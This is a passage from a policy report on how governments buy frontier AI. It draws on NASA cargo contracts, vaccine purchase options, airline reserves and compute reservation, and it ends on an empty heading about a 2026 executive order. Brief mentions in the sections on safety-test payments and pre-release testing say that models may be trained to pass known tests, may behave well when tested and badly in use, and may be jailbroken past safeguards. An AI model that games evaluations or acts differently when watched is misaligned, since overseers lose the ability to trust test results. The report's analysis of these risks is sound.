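NASA also gave up the right to end the agreements whenever it found this convenient. The government has that right in many of its contracts, according to NASA's final report on the programme. NASA could end these agreements only by mutual consent, if the company missed its milestones, or for reasons outside NASA's control, such as Congress refusing the money. This reduced the risk to private investors that the government would change its mind, but NASA had to rely on the milestones if it wanted to leave an agreement.

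In August 2006 NASA chose two companies from 20 applicants. SpaceX, then four years old, could earn up to $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler up to $207 million. GAO lists SpaceX's first nine milestones as follows.

| Due | SpaceX milestone | Payment ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | Project management plan | 23.1 |
| November 2006 | Requirements for first demonstration flight | 5.0 |
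| February 2007 | Preliminary design for first flight | 18.1 |
| March 2007 | First round of private financing | 10.0 |
| March 2007 | Requirements for second flight | 31.1 |
| August 2007 | Detailed design for first flight | 8.1 |
| October 2007 | Requirements for third flight | 22.3 |
| December 2007 | Preliminary design for second flight | 21.1 |
| March 2008 | First firing of the Draco thruster | 6.0 |

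SpaceX earned the first eight payments, half of the $278 million total, by completing plans, reviews and a financing round. The ninth payment was the first to require a hardware test. By June 2009, about 18 months before its first demonstration flight, SpaceX had received $234 million, or 84% of the total. The young company needed the early cash, but this left NASA with only $44 million to withhold during the part of the work most likely to fail. The final demonstration, originally due in September 2009, took place in May 2012.

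NASA was willing to renegotiate. In 2010 SpaceX proposed combining its second and third flights. NASA recounts that its officials first saw this as taking too much risk to save money. They agreed in 2011, on condition that the spacecraft spend extra days in orbit completing the second flight's tests before approaching the station. SpaceX could still fly the third mission separately if those tests failed.

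#### Stopping Rocketplane Kistler

Rocketplane Kistler had an advanced design and little money, so NASA made it prove early that it could raise private capital. The company raised its first $40 million a month late. It then persuaded NASA to merge its remaining financing milestones into one, which required it to raise $500 million by May 2007. NASA extended the deadline to July, but the company had raised only $300 million by then. NASA gave notice in September and ended the agreement in October.

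NASA had paid the company $32.1 million, about 15% of the possible total. Four months later, NASA awarded $170 million of the unspent money to a replacement, Orbital Sciences. Staged procurement worked as intended here, because NASA discovered the problem before it had spent most of the money.

Rocketplane Kistler blamed its failure to raise money on NASA's refusal to promise any later purchases. Investors could not tell whether there would be a customer, and in April 2007 NASA extended its contract with the Russian space agency by $719 million, which suggested that NASA might not need American deliveries for some years. The company also had other problems, including the start of the mortgage crisis and restrictions on foreign ownership, and SpaceX survived the same uncertainty. Still, an option leaves the supplier with the risk that the buyer will not buy. The supplier will want a higher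 price for bearing that risk, or may fail to raise money at all.

#### Buying before the demonstration

In December 2008 NASA signed contracts worth $3.5 billion for 20 deliveries. SpaceX received $1.6 billion for 12 flights and Orbital $1.9 billion for eight. Neither company had flown a demonstration, and Orbital's agreement was only ten months old. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Commercial Cargo* (2013) notes that these contracts were not tied to the development milestones. NASA had planned to finish testing before it bought, but it was now doing both at once. Governments later did much the same with COVID-19 vaccines, ordering doses before the trials had finished.

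NASA had few alternatives left. It expected to be 40 tonnes short of cargo capacity between 2010 and 2015. Russia would need at least two years to build more cargo ships, Europe and Japan planned no extra ones, and NASA's own new spacecraft would not be ready before 2015. GAO reported that a delay in 2011 would leave NASA unable to keep six astronauts on the station. William Gerstenmaier, NASA's head of space operations, conceded there was no backup "per se", according to *NASA Taps SpaceX, Orbital Sciences to Haul Cargo to Space Station*.

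At the end of 2008 NASA could still legally stop the development agreements if the companies missed their milestones, but it would then have had to do without much of its new station. Officials had seen the programme as a side bet in 2006, but by 2011 the cargo companies were "too important to fail", in the words of NASA's final report. This change happened more because the Shuttle was nearing retirement than because of anything the companies did.

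NASA's later payments reflect its dependence. In 2011 it added $118 million to each company's agreement, which raised the supposedly fixed price of SpaceX's development by 42% and of Orbital's by 69%. GAO told Congress that the money paid for new milestones, such as more ground and flight tests to reduce the remaining risks. The extra tests were probably sensible, but a buyer with other options could have asked the companies to cover more of the cost.

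Orbital also received much of its delivery money early. In 2013 the NASA Office of Inspector General found that the company was on track to collect up to 70% of the payments for six of its eight deliveries before its demonstration flight. The inspectors objected in particular to about $150 million for the fourth and fifth deliveries. NASA replied that delaying construction of the spacecraft would have been riskier. Both positions are reasonable, but NASA could put keeping the station supplied ahead of the inspectors' concern about money because it no longer seriously expected to cancel the contract.

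#### What NASA got for its money

Both companies reached the station, SpaceX in May 2012 and Orbital in September 2013. NASA paid $396 million towards SpaceX's system, and the company put in about $454 million. Using a cost model, NASA estimated that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in the traditional way would cost between $443 million and $4 billion. The actual cost was about $400 million, so the estimated saving was between about 10% and 90%, depending on which end of the model's range is used.

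NASA never had a purchase option in the strict sense, because the development agreements did not fix a price for deliveries. It was protected instead by holding a new competition for the deliveries and by being the only customer that wanted cargo taken to the station, which meant nobody could outbid it. SpaceX charged an average of about $133 million per flight and Orbital about $238 million, though the two spacecraft differed and only SpaceX's could bring cargo back. NASA later ordered more flights, for a total of 31 missions worth $5.9 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Commercial Resupply Services to the International Space Station*.

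An AI developer has many other customers, so a government that helps pay for a model without agreeing on a price has no such protection. It also cannot expect as much influence over the design as NASA had when SpaceX dropped plans for a smaller rocket and built the Falcon 9 to carry more cargo.

### From prototype to production in US defence

NASA held a second competition before it bought deliveries, but the Pentagon doesn't always have to. Under section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code, it may pay for a prototype through an other transaction agreement and then give the same supplier a production contract without a new competition. It can do this only if it chose the supplier competitively for the prototype agreement and the supplier successfully completed the prototype.

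The law is meant to attract companies that do not usually work for the military. A prototype project generally qualifies if such a company plays a significant part in it, or if private parties pay at least a third of the cost. A senior official can also approve a project in exceptional circumstances. The Pentagon used prototype agreements of this kind for its 2025 deals with AI developers.

A successful prototype makes a supplier much more likely to win the production contract, so under the bargaining rule the supplier should accept more burdensome conditions during the prototype stage. This route saves the government time, but the law does not fix the production price, and the government gives up competition just as the supplier's bargaining position becomes strongest. An agency that wants a real purchase option has to negotiate production prices at the start, while rivals are still bidding.

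"Successfully completed" is also a flexible standard. Pentagon guidance lets an official approve production if the prototype met its main technical goals, met the agreed measures of success, or produced an unexpectedly favourable result. This makes sense for research, where the most useful discovery may be unplanned, but it also lets officials who already want the product choose the criteria for success after seeing the results.

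An agency may try to turn a small prototype into a much larger production agreement. In February 2018 the Pentagon announced a production agreement worth up to $950 million with REAN Cloud, a small company that had been moving military computer systems to commercial cloud services under a prototype agreement. The Pentagon cut the ceiling to $65 million the next month, after complaints from the industry. Oracle, a competitor, challenged the award before GAO, which also rules on disputes over federal contracts. GAO upheld the challenge because the prototype agreement had not provided for production and REAN Cloud had not finished all the prototype work, and it recommended that the Army cancel the award.

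Congress has since allowed follow-on production even if the original request for proposals did not mention it, though the supplier must still complete the prototype. Potential rivals may therefore decline to bid for a small trial without realising that a large order depends on it.

### Keeping regulatory choices open

The same reasoning can apply to laws. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argue that governments should avoid strict AI rules for now while building the ability to regulate later.

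The argument starts from the possibility that AI will change society within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows which capabilities or dangers will come with it, but a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight. Competent agencies take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of danger will have to act without the staff or information it needs. But rules written too early may be wrong, and they are hard to remove.

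Winter and Bullock therefore recommend measures that cost taxpayers money but place little burden on developers. These include confidential reports to government, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security and higher pay for technical staff. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit on these measures, because the stakes justify the spending even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted. In the option formula, c is tiny next to the loss that the government might avoid.

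That holds only if the government could use the option in time and developers lose little in the meantime. Winter and Bullock admit that reporting duties could become a burden if officials design them badly. They also take seriously the objection that a government with more power over AI may use it too early or against its opponents. They want legislatures to supervise the agencies, and they deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. These safeguards solve only part of the problem, because a testing agency that cannot seize a company itself can still produce findings that help a government do so.

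The essay covers purchasing only briefly, though it suggests making security standards a condition of federal contracts, as the Pentagon already does for cybersecurity. Its case for investing in expertise also applies directly to buyers. In the worked example, improving a test's accuracy from 80% to 95% raises the value of the option from 4 to about 12, so the government could spend up to 8 on better testing for that one purchase. Winter and Bullock report that Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and they consider even the British amount far too little.

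### Buying models that soon fall behind

Staged procurement developed around products that stay useful for years, but AI models improve much faster than those products do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if the best model can handle a one-hour task when an agency signs a contract, the best model two years later, after six doublings, can handle a 64-hour task.

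The trend may not last, and very long tasks are hard to measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, considers its results unreliable above 16 hours. But even if task length doubled only about every seven months, the slower pace METR measured for 2019 to 2025, it would grow about elevenfold in two years.

A right to buy one named model therefore loses value quickly, especially for uses such as cyber defence. In the worked example, the option is no longer worth its price of 20 once the good product's value to the government falls from 150 to 120, which competing models could cause within months. Fixing the purchase price at 80 doesn't help if a rival later offers the same capability for 30. The agency should be able to pay the agreed price or the current public price, whichever is lower.

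Shorter contracts help only if testing also speeds up. If an agency takes six months to approve a model, the best models will handle tasks nearly three times as long by the time anyone uses it. An agency could approve the surrounding system once, including its access controls and connections to government data, and then run a shorter set of tests on each new model. Contracts can also be too short, because a developer will not build a secure facility for a customer that may leave in three months. A one-year contract with options to renew seems a fair compromise for most uses, though the length of tasks the best models can handle will double three times in that year.

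#### Rights to successor models

An agency can instead buy access to whatever the developer offers next, but a successor is hard to define. If the contract covers only new versions of one product, the developer can release its best model under another name. A better clause would cover the most capable general-purpose model that the developer sells to any customer, and give the agency access within a set number of days of the first sale. An agency that also wants models the developer uses only internally will have to ask for them explicitly and probably pay much more.

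Developers are unlikely to promise unknown future models at today's price, since a more capable model may cost far more to run. A fixed discount on the public price is easier for them to accept, and it still stops them from charging the government more than other customers. The agency should also be able to keep using the old model for several months after a new one arrives, because the new model may behave differently and cause systems that worked with the old one to fail.

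Successor rights are meant to protect the option, but they can slowly increase lock-in because an agency that receives every new model from one developer has little reason to try another.

#### Several suppliers and portable systems

Suppose the government in the worked example funds two developers at 20 each, with an option to buy from either at 80. If their chances of success are independent, at least one of them will have a good product three times out of four. The value is −40 + ¾ × 70, or 12.5, slightly less than the 15 from a single developer. So if the price is fixed and leaving is easy, the second supplier isn't worth its cost. But with one supplier and either lock-in or an open price, the value was −5. If a second supplier prevents those problems, it is worth paying for. NASA's experience with Rocketplane Kistler supports this conclusion.

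The two suppliers have to be independent in practice. Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* describes the markets for cloud computing and AI models as closely linked, because three companies dominate cloud computing and have invested heavily in model developers, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon has in Anthropic. An agency that buys two models but runs both on one company's cloud can still lose both at once.

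Eyre suggests contract terms that would make it cheaper to leave a supplier. Agencies could require several cloud providers, ban fees for moving data out, and require that data produced by the system return to the government. They could also forbid the supplier from using government data to improve its other products, because that use would give the supplier an advantage in the next competition. Cloud providers already offer to keep sensitive data separate, so some of these terms would cost them little.

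An agency buying AI models also needs to keep its instructions, test questions and records of past results in a form that works with other models. In the worked example, cutting the cost of leaving from 50 to 20 raises the value from −5 to 5, so portability is worth up to 10. The agency can check whether the spending worked by running part of its operations on the rival model for a week each year. The US military had come to depend on Claude by the time of its dispute with Anthropic, and would have benefited from such a drill beforehand.

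#### Safety tests as a condition of payment

A government could make part of each payment depend on safety tests, much as NASA paid SpaceX for firing a thruster. The contract would name the dangerous behaviour to test for, such as helping a user attack a power grid, and the highest failure rate the government will accept. It would also settle who runs the test and whether a failure leads to a repair and a second test, a lower price, or the end of the contract. Winter and Bullock favour a similar approach to regulation, using if-then commitments, under which a stricter duty begins only when a specified trigger occurs. In a contract, the trigger could be a new capability, so that the developer has to add safeguards only if the model needs them.

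Testing software is in some respects harder than testing a thruster. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass, so the government needs secret questions. The developer can also change the model after it passes, so significant updates should require a new test. A model may also behave well in a test and badly in use, and no contract can fully remove that source of error.

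Payment timing can be stricter than it was for SpaceX. Frontier developers do not need a government's money to finish their models, so the government can withhold most of the payment until after the tests without endangering the work, but doing so also puts little pressure on them.

Withholding payment also works only if the agency can do without the new model while the developer fixes it. An agency that has kept the previous model running, or has a second supplier ready, can wait a few months. Otherwise its officials will be under pressure to pass a model that failed.

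## Reserving production capacity and access in advance

A government can negotiate a good price for a product and still not get it if the supplier has already sold all its output to other buyers. This happened to many governments that wanted COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, and it could happen to an agency that needs a large amount of computing power in the same week as everyone else. Governments have four main ways to reserve output before they know whether they will use it.

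| Arrangement | Who pays in advance | Who carries the risk that nobody needs the output | What triggers delivery | If the government orders nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid reservation | The government pays a fee | The government, up to the fee; the supplier or a go-between for the rest | The government uses its right to buy | It loses the fee |
| Advance order with an option for more | The government commits to the first order | The government for the first order; the supplier for capacity it keeps for the option | Completion or approval of the product, then a second decision for the option | It still owes for the first order, and the option lapses |
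| Standby duty in exchange for regular business | Nobody pays a separate fee, but the supplier gets ordinary government work | The supplier, which has to stay ready | An official activates the duty | The supplier keeps the ordinary work |
| Legal priority order | Nobody | Other customers, whose orders wait | An official places an order under the law | Nothing changes |

### Paying COVAX for a right to refuse

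COVAX was an international scheme for buying COVID-19 vaccines jointly. Gavi, a vaccine organisation, managed the purchasing. Donors paid for the vaccines of 92 poorer countries, and richer countries paid for their own. Each self-financing country chose what share of its population to cover, from 10% to 50%, and picked one of two arrangements described in Gavi's *COVAX Facility Explainer*.

Under the committed arrangement, a country paid $1.60 per dose upfront and guaranteed another $8.95, for an estimated full cost of $10.55. It then had to buy whichever approved vaccines COVAX allocated to it. It could refuse a vaccine only if the price exceeded $21.10 a dose, twice the estimate, and only if it had set that limit when it joined.

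Under the optional arrangement, a country paid $3.10 per dose upfront and guaranteed $0.40. It could turn down any vaccine before COVAX signed with the manufacturer, and again when COVAX confirmed the order. A country that declined at the second point did not get back the money COVAX had already invested in that vaccine on its behalf, though it could try to trade its doses or donate them. It might also have to wait longer for a different vaccine.

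In Gavi's example, a country of 70 million people that wants to give 30% of them two doses each needs 42 million doses.

| | Committed | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Paid upfront | $67.2 million | $130.2 million |
| Guaranteed | $375.9 million | $16.8 million |
| Most it could owe at the estimated price if it wanted no doses | $443.1 million | $147.0 million |

Gavi expected the total cost per dose to be the same either way. If the optional country bought the doses, it would therefore only have paid the extra $63 million earlier, and the money would be an added cost only if it declined them. In the option formula, the $63 million is the higher upfront payment made in return for the right to decline the doses.

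COVAX's contracts for many vaccines protected countries well against the failure of any one of them, but much less well against a shortage. The original plan for 2021, according to a Gavi white paper, was to provide 950 million doses for poorer countries, up to 950 million for self-financing countries and up to 100 million for people such as refugees. Gavi (2021) told its board that by 6 June 2021 COVAX had deals for 2.155 billion doses that year but had delivered only a little over 80 million. In September, according to Gavi, COVAX lowered its forecast for the year to 1.425 billion doses, with just over 200 million for self-financing countries, about a fifth of their original maximum. COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022.

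The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *COVAX* (2021) lists export restrictions first among the reasons for the program's vaccine shortfall, followed by trouble expanding factories and slow regulatory approval. COVAX had relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India. Devex reports that when India suffered a severe outbreak, its government restricted exports at the end of March 2021, which cut COVAX off from the institute's AstraZeneca doses. COVAX's contract with the manufacturer did not bind the Indian government.

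COVAX also joined the queue for doses late. Gavi told Health Policy Watch that manufacturers had committed most of their 2021 doses before COVAX had enough money, and then served countries with direct contracts first. Gavi wanted manufacturers to disclose which deals they were prioritising and when. It had an interest in blaming others, but its account fits the delivery figures, since rich countries with direct contracts were vaccinating quickly at the time.

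As doses ran short, Gavi also dropped its plan to divide them equally between poorer and self-financing countries, and expected at least three-quarters to go to the poorer ones. This was fair, because many richer countries had other supplies. Britain, for example, paid £71 million for the right to buy up to 27 million doses under the optional arrangement (the contract is on Contracts Finder, a British government site), but this was extra insurance, as it had ordered far more directly from manufacturers. The right to refuse doses was of little use to a self-financing country without direct contracts, because it was offered hardly any.

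### First orders and options in the US vaccine contracts

The US bought directly from manufacturers through Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop and produce COVID-19 vaccines. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, with an option to buy 500 million more, according to Fortune (2020). The government would pay only after regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it, so Pfizer carried the risk of failure.

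The government took on more of that risk with Johnson & Johnson. The US health department (HHS) fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* describes an August 2020 agreement to spend about $1 billion on large-scale manufacturing. The government would own the resulting 100 million doses and could buy more. If the trials had failed, those doses would have been useless. For Moderna, the Congressional Research Service (2020) lists $3.1 billion for 200 million doses and $955 million of other federal support.

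By December 2020, trials had shown Pfizer's vaccine to be about 95% effective, and governments everywhere wanted it. The US paid $1.95 billion for a second 100 million doses, the same price as before the trial results. Agreeing on terms early may have saved it a lot of money, since each extra dollar per dose would have cost $100 million.

The delivery date was harder to secure. Fortune reports that the two sides had spent weeks discussing how to deliver the extra doses by the end of June 2021. Pfizer had asked the government to use the Defense Production Act to help it obtain more equipment. Pfizer eventually promised at least 70 million doses by 30 June and the rest by 31 July, according to the US Department of Defense (now the Department of War). The new agreement kept options on another 400 million doses. The US had a right to buy more, but still had to negotiate for factory time. A purchase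 option therefore needs a delivery deadline and some reserved capacity as well as a price.

A GAO review cited by WGCU (2021) found that the first contracts with Pfizer and Moderna were expected to yield a combined 55 million doses by the end of 2020, far fewer than officials had talked about in public.

The European Union also combined firm and optional orders. The European Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* with Valneva, a French company, covered 24.3 million doses, with options on another 35.7 million. Valneva's vaccine missed the approval deadline in April 2022, which gave the Commission the right to end the agreement. The Commission could use that right as leverage because Europe had plenty of other vaccines and no longer needed the doses, and it negotiated the order down to 1.25 million.

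### Airlines on standby

The US military occasionally needs far more transport aircraft than it could keep busy in peacetime. Since the early 1950s it has relied on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a group of American airlines that pledge some of their aircraft for emergencies. The airlines own and operate the aircraft and normally use them for commercial flights. They must keep enough crews to fly the pledged aircraft intensively.

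The military can call up the fleet in three stages. Stage I covers a regional crisis, Stage II a major war and Stage III a national mobilisation. The head of US Transportation Command activates a stage with the defence secretary's approval. Airlines must have aircraft ready within 24 hours in Stages I and II and within 48 hours in Stage III, and the government pays for the flights.

In return, the military gives member airlines most of its peacetime charter business, with larger shares for airlines that pledge more. In the 2007 financial year, it guaranteed $379 million of business and expected to award over $2.1 billion more. Only about 15% of the expected total was guaranteed, but an airline that stayed out would have lost its chance at most of the rest.

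The military has activated the fleet three times. It called up Stage I in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and moved to Stage II in January 1991. It used Stage I again for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and for the evacuation of Afghanistan in August 2021, when it requested 18 aircraft from six airlines. Military aircraft flew people out of Kabul, and the airlines' aircraft carried them onward from safer airports.

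Call-ups are rare enough for the bargain to suit airlines. Airlines have been called up in three crises in about seventy years, so the chance in any year is roughly 4%. If a call-up would cost an airline $200 million in lost customers and disruption, the expected cost is about $8 million a year. Joining is worthwhile if membership brings in more than that in extra profit, after paying for crews and training. The military can weaken the bargain by cutting its peacetime flying, because airlines then earn less for the same duty.

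The arrangement also works because a passenger jet can carry soldiers without much modification. A standby duty would be much less useful if the supplier first had to build or redesign something.

### Orders that go first by law

The Defense Production Act lets the US government get priority for its orders without paying a reservation fee. When an official attaches a priority rating to an order, a company that normally supplies the item must usually accept the order and delay unrated work if necessary to deliver on time. There are two ratings, DO and DX, and DX orders take priority over DO orders.

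The Pentagon places around 300,000 rated orders a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies. Longterm Wiki's *US Government Authority Over Commercial AI Infrastructure*, an online reference page, says the government must pay companies fair market prices and that no court has blocked the act's use in a declared emergency. A company can reject a rated order on certain grounds, for example if the buyer refuses its usual terms of sale or wants something the company does not supply. If it accepts, the act protects it from damages claims by customers whose orders it delays as a result, so those customers bear much of the loss.

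Priority orders change who receives output first, but they don't increase it. During the pandemic, helping Pfizer get the equipment it wanted could have left less for other manufacturers. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute, COVAX's main supplier, publicly asked President Biden to let vaccine materials leave the US. American officials said that they had not banned exports, but companies with rated orders had to fill those first. The institute thus faced shortages partly because the US government had legal priority over the same materials.

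Longterm Wiki suggests that the government could order Microsoft, Amazon or Meta to dedicate groups of AI chips to government work before serving commercial customers. Such an order seems easier to justify for Microsoft and Amazon, which already rent out computing, than for a company that mainly uses its chips for its own products. It is also much closer to the act's original purpose than forcing a developer to retrain a model. No publicly known case shows how a cloud company or a court would respond to a large order of this kind.

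### What is scarce in AI

A trained model is a set of files, so a developer can copy it to another computer quickly and cheaply. Running each copy is expensive because it requires specialised chips, which need electricity, cooling and fast connections, and a long task may occupy those chips for hours. The UK Government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) names computing power and the energy to sustain it as the constraints on AI's expansion.

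A government can't stockpile computing as it does vaccines or oil, because any time a chip sits idle is lost. A computing reserve must therefore consist of working machines that either sit idle until the government needs them or do work that can stop at short notice.

In a shortage, a developer can also keep its service running but make it worse by limiting how much each customer can use, responding more slowly, or sending some questions to a smaller model. An agency that has bought "access" may still have it but be unable to get its work done. The contract should therefore name the model and set a minimum volume of work per hour and a maximum delay.

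Chips are of limited use without permission to run the model. A developer can refuse to serve a customer, and its host government can restrict exports, as the US did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. India's restrictions on vaccine exports similarly reduced COVAX's supply. Some allied governments try to obtain both chips and permission by offering data centre capacity in return for access to models.

### Contract terms for an emergency

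An agency can ask for four kinds of protection, each of which covers a different danger.

| Contract term | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed computing capacity | Other customers using all the chips | Expensive if the chips stand idle; no use if the agency loses permission to run the model |
| Priority in a shortage | Waiting behind ordinary customers | Other customers may have the same promise |
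| Continued service during a dispute | A developer cutting off service to win an argument | An export order or court ruling can override it |
| A copy in secure government facilities | Sudden loss of the developer's service | Needs the agency's own chips and staff, and becomes outdated |

Guaranteed capacity is the easiest to price. Suppose an agency wants 1,000 chips available at all times and the market price is $3 per chip per hour. Keeping them idle for a year would cost $26.3 million. The provider could instead rent them at $1.80 to customers who accept interruptions, such as companies training models that can save their progress and resume later. The agency would then pay only the $1.20 difference, or $10.5 million a year, plus the remaining $1.80 per chip-hour when it used them. The agency also needs to know how quickly the provider can clear the machines, because getting the chips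 within an hour is very different from getting them within three days.

An agency that pays to reserve capacity should ask for a penalty for non-delivery that is larger than what the provider could earn by selling the same capacity to someone else. Cloud companies commonly compensate customers for interruptions with credits against later bills. A 10% credit does little for an agency that could not respond to a cyberattack, and it may cost the provider less than disappointing a larger customer would.

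Priority costs less because the agency doesn't pay for idle machines, but the contract has to state whose work will wait. If a provider has promised priority to customers who together need more than its total capacity, it can't keep all of those promises at once. The agency could require the provider to disclose how much priority capacity it has sold, and to let an auditor check afterwards whom it served first. Gavi wanted similar information from vaccine manufacturers. For an allied government, an American provider might also have to put a US priority order ahead of the ally's contract, and could be protected from a claim for damages.

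Continued service during a dispute matters more when the dispute is over how the agency may use a model. Standard US procurement contracts generally require the supplier to keep working during a dispute. The Pentagon's other transaction agreements for AI do not automatically include this duty, so the parties have to write it in. A fixed period, such as six months on the existing terms, would give the agency time to move to another model. The developer would probably want an exception for uses it considers dangerous or illegal. Those may be the uses in dispute, so the two sides should define the exception in advance.

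A copy of the weights in a government facility gives the strongest protection against a sudden loss of service. It is also the hardest for a developer to grant, because someone could steal the weights and the developer could no longer see how the agency uses the model. An independent custodian could hold an encrypted copy and release it only if the developer closed, broke the contract or stopped serving the agency. The agency would still need chips to run the model. A custodian in the developer's home country might have to obey an order blocking export. An allied government would therefore gain little unless the custodian and the chips were on its own territory and the developer's home government had approved the transfer in advance.

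A sensible mix would keep a copy of the model and enough chips to run it for the few tasks that can't stop, and rely on priority access or a second supplier for the rest. Britain has started paying for some of the technology this would require. LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* reports two contracts from December 2026. Doubleword received £2 million to help the government run leading models on infrastructure in Britain. Arondite received £3.1 million for a system that will let the Ministry of Defence change model suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. These are development contracts and don't reserve any capacity. The companies will keep the intellectual property they create, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*.

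No publicly known government contract for AI capacity has yet been tested in a serious shortage. Until one is, the vaccine contracts are the best evidence of how suppliers behave when they have promised several governments more than they can deliver.

### Britain's advance commitment for AI chips

An advance market commitment is a promise, made before anyone can supply a product, to buy it if it meets a set standard. The supplier pays for development, and the buyer pays only if the product meets the standard. Unlike the holder of an option, the buyer cannot back out just because its priorities have changed.

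In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2009 towards supplying poor countries with vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Manufacturers received a higher price for the early doses and had to keep supplying the vaccines afterwards at no more than $3.50 a dose. The vaccines were already close to completion, so the money mainly encouraged companies to build enough factory capacity. The example is therefore weaker evidence that such a promise can produce an invention.

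In November 2025, Britain announced a commitment of up to £100 million, subject to due diligence, to buy high-performance AI chips for public supercomputers, according to a ministerial letter (UK Government, 2025). The government would act as "first customer" for British start-ups, but only once their products reached a high performance benchmark, according to a statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), which reproduces parliamentary records.

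In June 2026 the government raised the sum to £150 million and limited it to chips for inference, or running models that have already been trained. It planned to award the money that summer and to spend another £250 million on specialised hardware later. Both sums are part of the £750 million for a public supercomputer. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from Britain's science and technology department seeking a site for the machine, still called the commitment "upcoming" on 29 July. DSIT expects the first chips to be in use in early 2028 and the first phase to need up to 10 megawatts of power.

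The delay matters because private money has moved faster. Fractile, a British company that designs inference chips, raised £165 million in May 2026. In November it raised more than £500 million from investors including two government-backed funds, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. The announcement did not mention an award under the commitment. The November round alone was more than three times the government's entire £150 million commitment. A first customer may still help Fractile prove that its chips work in a large system, but the company no longer needs the government's commitment to survive. The commitment could matter more to smaller firms, if they can meet the benchmark.

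If that benchmark is too low, the government may have to buy chips that nobody else wants, but if it is too high, investors will assume that the government will never have to pay. A target that looks ambitious in 2026 may also be ordinary by 2028, so the benchmark could require a start-up's chip to beat by a set margin the best established product on sale when the chip is delivered.

The commitment may give British researchers more computing power and the government another chip supplier, which would reduce its dependence on foreign companies. It does not give Britain a right to use a frontier model in an emergency. The government would gain influence over frontier developers later and indirectly, if the chips were good enough for the developers to want them too.

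Britain is also buying existing capacity. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025) valued a planned cloud purchase for researchers at £214.4 million. According to a separate DSIT notice, one supplier would manage the service and subcontract to several cloud providers. Using several providers would help if one failed, but the capacity is for everyday research and would not be held in reserve for a crisis.

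### A standby reserve for computing

No government appears to have contracted for a computing reserve modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Cloud companies would pledge chips to such a reserve, and only members could compete for certain government contracts. The government might call up 2% of each company's chips in a first stage, for a serious cyberattack, and 10% in a second, for a war. The companies would pause interruptible work first, and the government would pay an agreed rate for the hours it used.

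Cloud companies are better candidates for this bargain than model developers. Government work makes up less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so the threat of losing it is weak. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle already share a large Pentagon cloud programme, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, and have more regular government business to protect. Besides the pledged machines, the government would need permission from at least one developer to run a suitable model on them. The software would have to be installed and the security approvals completed before the emergency.

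A call-up could also cost a cloud company more than it costs an airline. Fewer people may want to fly during a war, which frees some aircraft, but during a large cyberattack, banks, hospitals and power companies would want AI help at the same time as the government. Taking chips from them could make the emergency worse, so the rules would have to protect essential services as well as government agencies. Regular drills would show how quickly companies could free the chips for government use and which customers would lose service.

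## Government access to models before release

Early access lets a government's specialists test a new model before customers use it. Without that access, even a government that has reserved computing power learns what the model can do only when the developer releases it. The US has arranged pre-release testing since 2024, although developers have no legal duty to submit their models.

### What early access consists of

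The government and the developer first have to agree on who tests the model. A civilian standards office can discuss its methods openly with companies. An intelligence agency knows more about how foreign hackers work but keeps most of its findings secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) also breaks into foreign networks, so a developer may want to know whether the agency will use the model for its own operations. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

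Developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so testers who receive an early version can miss abilities that appear later. If they wait for the final version, developers have little time to fix any problems before release.

The testers also need to know which safeguards are on. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers block others. Tests with these safeguards on show what an ordinary user could get from the model, while tests with them off show what a spy could do with stolen weights or a user could do with a jailbreak, a trick for getting around the safeguards.

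Long government tests before release shorten a developer's lead over its competitors. If a leading model stays ahead for only about three months, as jhallard estimates, a 30-day wait uses up a third of that lead. The developer loses less time if the government tests the model while the developer is still running its own final checks.

The agreement should limit what the government may do with the results. It could report them privately to the developer, warn banks and hospitals about weaknesses the model has found, publish them, or ask for a delay. A developer has more reason to cooperate if it expects useful findings than if it expects a ban.

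### The testing agreements of 2024 and 2026

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, that let it test their models before and after release. The office later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 the department announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI policy.

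CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The agreements gave officials no power to block a release, though the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* suggests the reviews could still affect how and when models are released.

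Other parts of the government had to arrange their own access. In April 2026 Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the NSA and CAISI had access to it, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, did not. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering government offices its own hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. This competition gives an agency some leverage, because a developer that withholds its model may lose the agency's business to a rival.

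### The executive order of June 2026

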